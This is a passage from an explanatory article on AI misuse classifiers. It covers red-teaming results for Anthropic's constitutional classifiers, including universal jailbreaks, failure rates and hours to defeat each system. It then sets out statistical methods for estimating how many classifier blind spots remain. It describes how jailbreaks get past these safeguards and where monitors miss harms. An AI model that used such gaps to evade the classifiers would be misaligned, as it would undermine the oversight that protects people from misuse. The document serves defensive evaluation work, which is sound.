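|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

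The exchange classifier failed less than half as often as the system it replaced, but the counts are small. It received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems, or 24.5%. If both had the same true failure rate, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of falling to the exchange classifier. The probability that two or fewer would do so is:

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

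Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this good about a quarter of the time. The same calculation gives about 15% for the final system's single failure, compared with the original system's 13. The three later systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If their true failure rate were the same as the original system's, they would do this well only about 4% or 5% of the time.

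That is moderately good evidence that the newer systems as a group are harder to get past. But the calculation treats each query as an independent attempt, whereas one person may send thousands of queries to develop a single technique. Luck therefore affects the results more than these percentages suggest.

The comparison also can't isolate the benefit of seeing the whole exchange. The new system used a larger model to judge replies than the old one did, which is why compute use rose by half. The systems also guarded different Claude models, though the team doubts this mattered much, because earlier tests had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

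Before the last two tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped participants or gave them more reason to persist. But Anthropic cut the rewards for techniques that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged participants from reporting partial successes.

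The time needed to find a failure is even harder to compare, because the published figures measure different things. Four techniques got answers to all eight questions from the old system, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one technique did so on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The figures for the last two systems, 33 hours on average and 30 hours, refer to serious failures that did not yield answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. The drop from 100 to 30 hours therefore doesn't mean the final system was easier to defeat. Its 30 hours was the longest that any of the four systems lasted before its first serious failure.

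Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result of such a test therefore depends on who is attacking and what tools they have. The final system's record comes from an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, which may not have included a comparable effort.

The old system refused the largest share of real traffic and still failed most often, so refusing more does not by itself explain the lower failure rates. For the red-teaming tests, the team had set the thresholds of the old system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of the same public collection of conversations. The final system refused slightly more real traffic than the two-stage one (0.050% compared with 0.036%), so part of its apparent advantage may come from flagging more. Its refusal rate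 was still a tiny fraction of the first prototype's.

Most attacks also made the model's answers worse. When the team applied two of the techniques that had worked against the old design, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Because the loss varied so much, the team expected that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

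### Detectors that make different mistakes

The two-stage system reduced costs by having a small classifier screen every exchange and send suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. But the larger classifier never checks the exchanges that the small one passes, so the system misses any harmful exchange that the first stage misses.

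Anthropic's first stage looks for likely jailbreaks. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's filter for GPT-5 first checks only whether the content relates to biology. A broad topic check seems more likely to send an unfamiliar kind of biological harm to the second stage, which still has to recognise it.

The first stage of Anthropic's final system is a probe that reads the internal activations of the Claude model it guards. The probe needs almost no extra compute because Claude has already computed the activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

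The team compared the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work it had never used for training. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two did better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, whose scores were more alike. The team chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

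The gain came from reading a different source of information. The team trained the probe on only about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not improve it. But the probe learned from the scores of a larger classifier, so it probably misses some of the same harms. Training on the original labels gave similar results, but those labels came from the same written rules and could not cover a harm that the rules left out.

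Anthropic still suggests improving later versions with better data, using automated red-teaming and examples written close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. The 2026 paper also warns that developers who rely only on artificial tests can overfit their classifiers to a limited set of cases, so it recommends regular testing by human attackers.

A more recent method goes further beyond the categories in a constitution. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude now gives a short safety assessment of each conversation after it replies. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. Because the assessment can draw on Anthropic's general usage policy, it can pick up harms that a classifier for biological weapons was not designed to flag.

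Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has, since June 2026, revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They say it has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A detector that misses different cases from the old classifier can supply retraining examples that the old one would never have selected.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate is reasonable for choosing conversations to review, but it is 20 times the share of traffic that the January system refused. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it isn't affected by harms that both miss.

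## How can coverage of unforeseen harms be measured?

Developers who run curation loops often track what share of attacks succeed in each round. In the offensive-language study, this share fell from 74% to 18%. A falling rate means that the current searchers find the classifier harder to fool, possibly only because they have run out of ideas. Suppose a classifier has 100 types of failure and the red team's methods can find only 20 of them. If retraining repairs 18 of those 20, the team's success rate will probably fall sharply, even though 82 of the 100 types remain.

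A test written by the same people who wrote the training data is limited by the same gaps. The hate-speech classifiers did worse on entries by annotators whose work was not in the training data. Even HateCheck, which other people wrote, resembled a list of weaknesses that the annotators had been given.

Automated searchers also tend to find the same things. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) tested AI coding agents on 20 software projects, comparing the bugs they reported with 2,457 that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. The best agent found 21% of these bugs. Most of its other reports were probably real bugs too, since a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of the agents' unmatched findings. The study also compared nine runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with other models' results. The other models found 87% of the known bugs that all nine runs had found,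 but only 5% of those that all nine had missed. If the same is true of automated red-teaming, switching models adds less variety than developers might expect.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to judge how strongly a search that finds no serious failure suggests that a system is acceptable. Suppose a team would find a serious failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. It would then find nothing in 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so finding nothing is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable. If the team would instead find a failure in 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio is only 1.5. To estimate how often the team finds failures in unsafe systems, evaluators need a system with a known weakness. A developer could train a copy of the classifier without any examples of one harm, confirm that the copy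 misses it, and see whether the red team finds the weakness without a hint.

### What to hold out

A stronger test uses examples that differ from the training data in a known way.

| Held out of training | A good result suggests that the classifier | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| A harm category | can flag a harm without labelled examples of it | A similar category may remain in the training data |
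| Authors | does not depend on certain writers' habits | The new authors may have had the same instructions |
| A collection method | does not depend on traces of how people or programs made the examples | Every method may start from the same list of harms |
| A time period | copes with what people sent later | The same people may have sent it, on the same topics |

An independently written test can combine several of these. It is most useful if its writers have not seen the developer's list of known failures, because they might otherwise test for the same weaknesses.

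To test a classifier on a known harm category as if it were unforeseen, the developer has to rerun the curation loop from the first round without that category, and keep it out of the written rules, the generated examples and the data used to set thresholds. Removing the category only from the final training set is not enough, because an earlier classifier may have trained on it. That classifier's scores would have helped decide which other examples people labelled, and it may have supplied some labels itself. Repeating the test with several categories shows how much the result depends on which one is removed. The worst result may be the best guide to performance on a truly new harm, which may not closely resemble anything in the training data.

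Holding out a time period also tests novelty more realistically, because nobody chooses which harms to leave out. A developer can take a classifier it froze in January and test it on a form of misuse that first appeared in June. The underlying language model must also date from before June, since a later model may have been trained on text about the misuse.

All these tests should compare versions at the same false alarm rate. If the new version misses half as many examples of a novel harm as the old one but flags three times as much harmless text, the old version might have done as well with a lower threshold. The harmless text should include ordinary material on the same subject as the novel harm. Otherwise a classifier that flags every question about chemistry will appear to have recognised a new chemical threat.

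Measuring a low false alarm rate also takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 100,000 harmless inputs contains about 50 false alarms, with a margin of error of about 14.

### How many examples a low miss rate requires

If a classifier misses a share *p* of harmful inputs, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent harmful examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A developer who sees no misses in *n* examples can therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the miss rate, which is 1% for 300 examples.

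The table shows how many harmful examples a developer needs to rule out different miss rates, assuming the classifier catches them all. The last two columns show how many randomly chosen inputs people would have to label to find that many examples.

| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful examples needed | Labels if the harm is 1 in 100 inputs | Labels if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
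| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |

If a harm appears in 1 in 10,000 inputs and the classifier misses 0.1% of those cases, the harm gets through about once in 10 million inputs. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 30 million labels with no misses among them. At ten seconds per label, one person would need more than 40 years of full-time work. Auditing only the inputs that the classifier passes reduces this number by almost nothing.

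Labelling errors would also obscure the result. Redwood's labellers disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary snippets, and at that rate 30 million labels would produce 120,000 disagreements. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% would let through only about three harmful inputs in the same sample.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the examples are independent, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. Kaur's rough correction divides the number of examples by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examples per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 examples per template and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 3,000 is equivalent to about 880 independent examples, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Attacks that build on one another are an extreme case, and Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each adapted to the last result,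 as a single trial.

Showing that one version is better than another takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 examples per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000 examples per version. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues had 2,447 injurious snippets.

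### Cheaper audits of passed traffic

A developer can easily write 3,000 harmful examples, but the test result applies only to inputs like those. Kaur points out that a perfect score on one set of inputs puts no limit on failures in another unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur found that prompts from two widely used sets of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the sets may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

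Random audits avoid this problem because they sample the traffic. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how platforms could use these audits to measure recall. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which the paper shows can be misleading. A filter based on ten keywords was about 95% accurate on 1.7 million news comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

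To estimate recall, an auditor needs to know how many harmful comments the filter passed. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling:

1. Use a classifier to score all the passed comments and sort them into groups by score.
2. Label a few random comments from each group.
3. Label more from the groups where the first labels were most mixed.
4. Multiply each group's share of harmful comments by its size, and add up the results.

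The best versions needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels and every group contributes in proportion to its size.

The test was much easier than an audit for rare harms because 4.1% of the passed comments were toxic. By the standard formula, estimating that share to within a fifth of its value requires labelling about 2,200 randomly chosen comments. For a share of 1 in 10,000, it requires labelling about 960,000.

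Like importance weighting, stratified sampling gives the right estimate on average, but a single audit can easily miss a blind spot. If the lowest-scoring group has 900,000 inputs, of which 90 are harmful, an auditor who labels 500 random inputs from the group has a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

### Estimating how many failure types remain

Capture-recapture is a method from wildlife biology for estimating how many animals live in an area. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks. Developers could similarly use the overlap between the harms found by two red teams to estimate how many harms there are in total, including those neither team found.

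Suppose one team finds 40 types of failure and another, working separately, finds 30. If 12 of those 30 are also on the first team's list, the first team has found 40% of the second team's types. If it has also found 40% of all the types that exist, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The teams have found 58 different types between them, so about 42 remain unseen.

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, recommends a corrected formula, which here gives (41 × 31 ÷ 13) − 1, or about 97. The usual 95% interval runs from about 65 to 129, so there could be anywhere from 7 to 71 unseen types.

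Shared habits are a more serious problem, because they increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, there might be another 200 types of failure in languages that neither team speaks. The teams would still find 40 and 30 types, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be about 100.

The figures in *PROBE* allow a rough check against a known total. On average, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna found 7.6% of the 2,457 known bugs, or about 187, and 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another run. If the overlap was the same for the known bugs, the total estimated from two runs would be about 187 ÷ 0.57, or 330, which is less than a seventh of the true number.

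Early estimates of the size of the web had the same weakness. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how researchers in 1998 compared the pages found by six search engines. They treated their estimate as a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A later analysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, put the total about 2.5 times higher.

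Teams with different backgrounds and methods should give a better estimate, but if they deliberately split up the search, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The teams also need a consistent definition of a failure type. If "violence" counts as one type, almost any two teams will overlap completely. Paina and colleagues treated two bug reports as the same if fixing the cause of one would also fix the other. A similar rule for a classifier would count two misses as the same type if retraining on one also corrects the other.

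Engineers at Bell Labs studied capture-recapture for finding design faults in software as early as 1993. Geer suggested having at least three independent teams attack the same program, but knew of nobody who had used the method to estimate undiscovered security flaws. There seems to be no published example in AI red-teaming either. In text classification, *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied the method to two filters that searched 2,000 market descriptions for relevant ones. The filters flagged 49 and 56 descriptions, with 30 flagged by both, which gives an estimated total of about 91 relevant descriptions. The paper treats this figure as a diagnostic, because the estimate is too low when the filters miss the same texts.

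### The chance that the next failure is new

The number of unseen types matters less if people rarely encounter them. The Good-Turing estimator, published in 1953, instead estimates the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If an audit finds 500 misses and 15 types appear only once, there is about a 3% chance that the next miss will be of a new type.

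Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose this estimator for deciding when to release software. They call the result an upper bound, but it exceeds the true value only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true value 28%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

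A developer who checks repeatedly and stops at the first reassuring result needs a stronger guarantee. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a 95% upper limit on how often new types of failure appear, which remains valid however often the developer checks. The method works like a series of bets that new types of failure are rarer than a given limit. The bettor gains a little when a test reveals nothing new and loses money when a new type appears. If the bettor's money grows to 20 times the starting amount, the developer can accept the limit. The method spreads the money over bets that start at different times, so that the discoveries expected early in testing don't ruin them all.

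They tested this on records of coding agents' work, sorted into 538 types of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. When a cheap, less reliable labeller handled most sessions, they needed fewer trusted labels (896) but more sessions (8,943). Even the trusted labels came from AI judges, not people.

The guarantee holds only if every true failure has some chance of receiving a trusted label, including those the cheap labeller labels harmless. The test inputs must also come from the same mix as real use, or differ from it in a known way. Red-teamers' findings do not meet this condition because they choose inputs to cause failures. The mix in real use may also shift after release if attackers change their methods. The method also gives every failure the same weight. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, no sampling method can put an upper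 limit on expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Ordinary sampling needs a million attempts, on average, to find a failure that happens once in a million. Several methods try to reach rare failures in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the probability of a rare output into a product of larger probabilities. In the simplest version, one in ten attempts reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six stages. With 1,000 samples per stage, the estimate takes 6,000 samples.

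The method needs a score for how close each attempt is getting to failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activations to decide which half-finished outputs to sample from more. Training a separate model to guide the search is harder because it needs examples of the failure, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding them is itself a rare-event problem.

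*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small sample of queries to a much larger set. It measures how likely each query in the sample is to produce a harmful output, and finds that the highest of these probabilities follow a regular trend as the sample grows. It then uses the trend to forecast the highest probabilities in the larger set. The forecast assumes that the trend continues, so it could be wrong if the larger set contains an entirely different kind of failure.

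These methods estimate how often a language model produces a failure, but developers could adapt them to a classifier's misses. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a staged method for their injury classifier. A program would generate harmful inputs, keep those with lower scores, vary them, and repeat until some fell below the threshold. The result would apply only to inputs the program could generate, and it could miss a blind spot altogether. The courteous scams in the earlier example score near zero from the start, and a program that gradually rewords threats may never produce one.

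### Harms that nobody recognises

Every design described here needs a person or program to decide which inputs are harmful. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires an oversight process that can recognise a catastrophe in any new example. This assumption was reasonable for injuries in stories, but it is much less certain for a technical request whose danger no annotator understands, or for a message that does harm only in combination with others the annotator hasn't seen.

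If annotators label a harmful input harmless because they don't recognise the harm, and the classifier passes it, the audit records a correct decision. A larger sample only adds more of these errors. Two red teams can't count a failure that neither recognises, and an estimator for new types of failure treats it as a success.

Developers can at least keep their audit samples, where privacy rules allow, and relabel them once someone identifies a new harm. This would show how often earlier classifiers had missed that harm, but only after people had learned what to look for.
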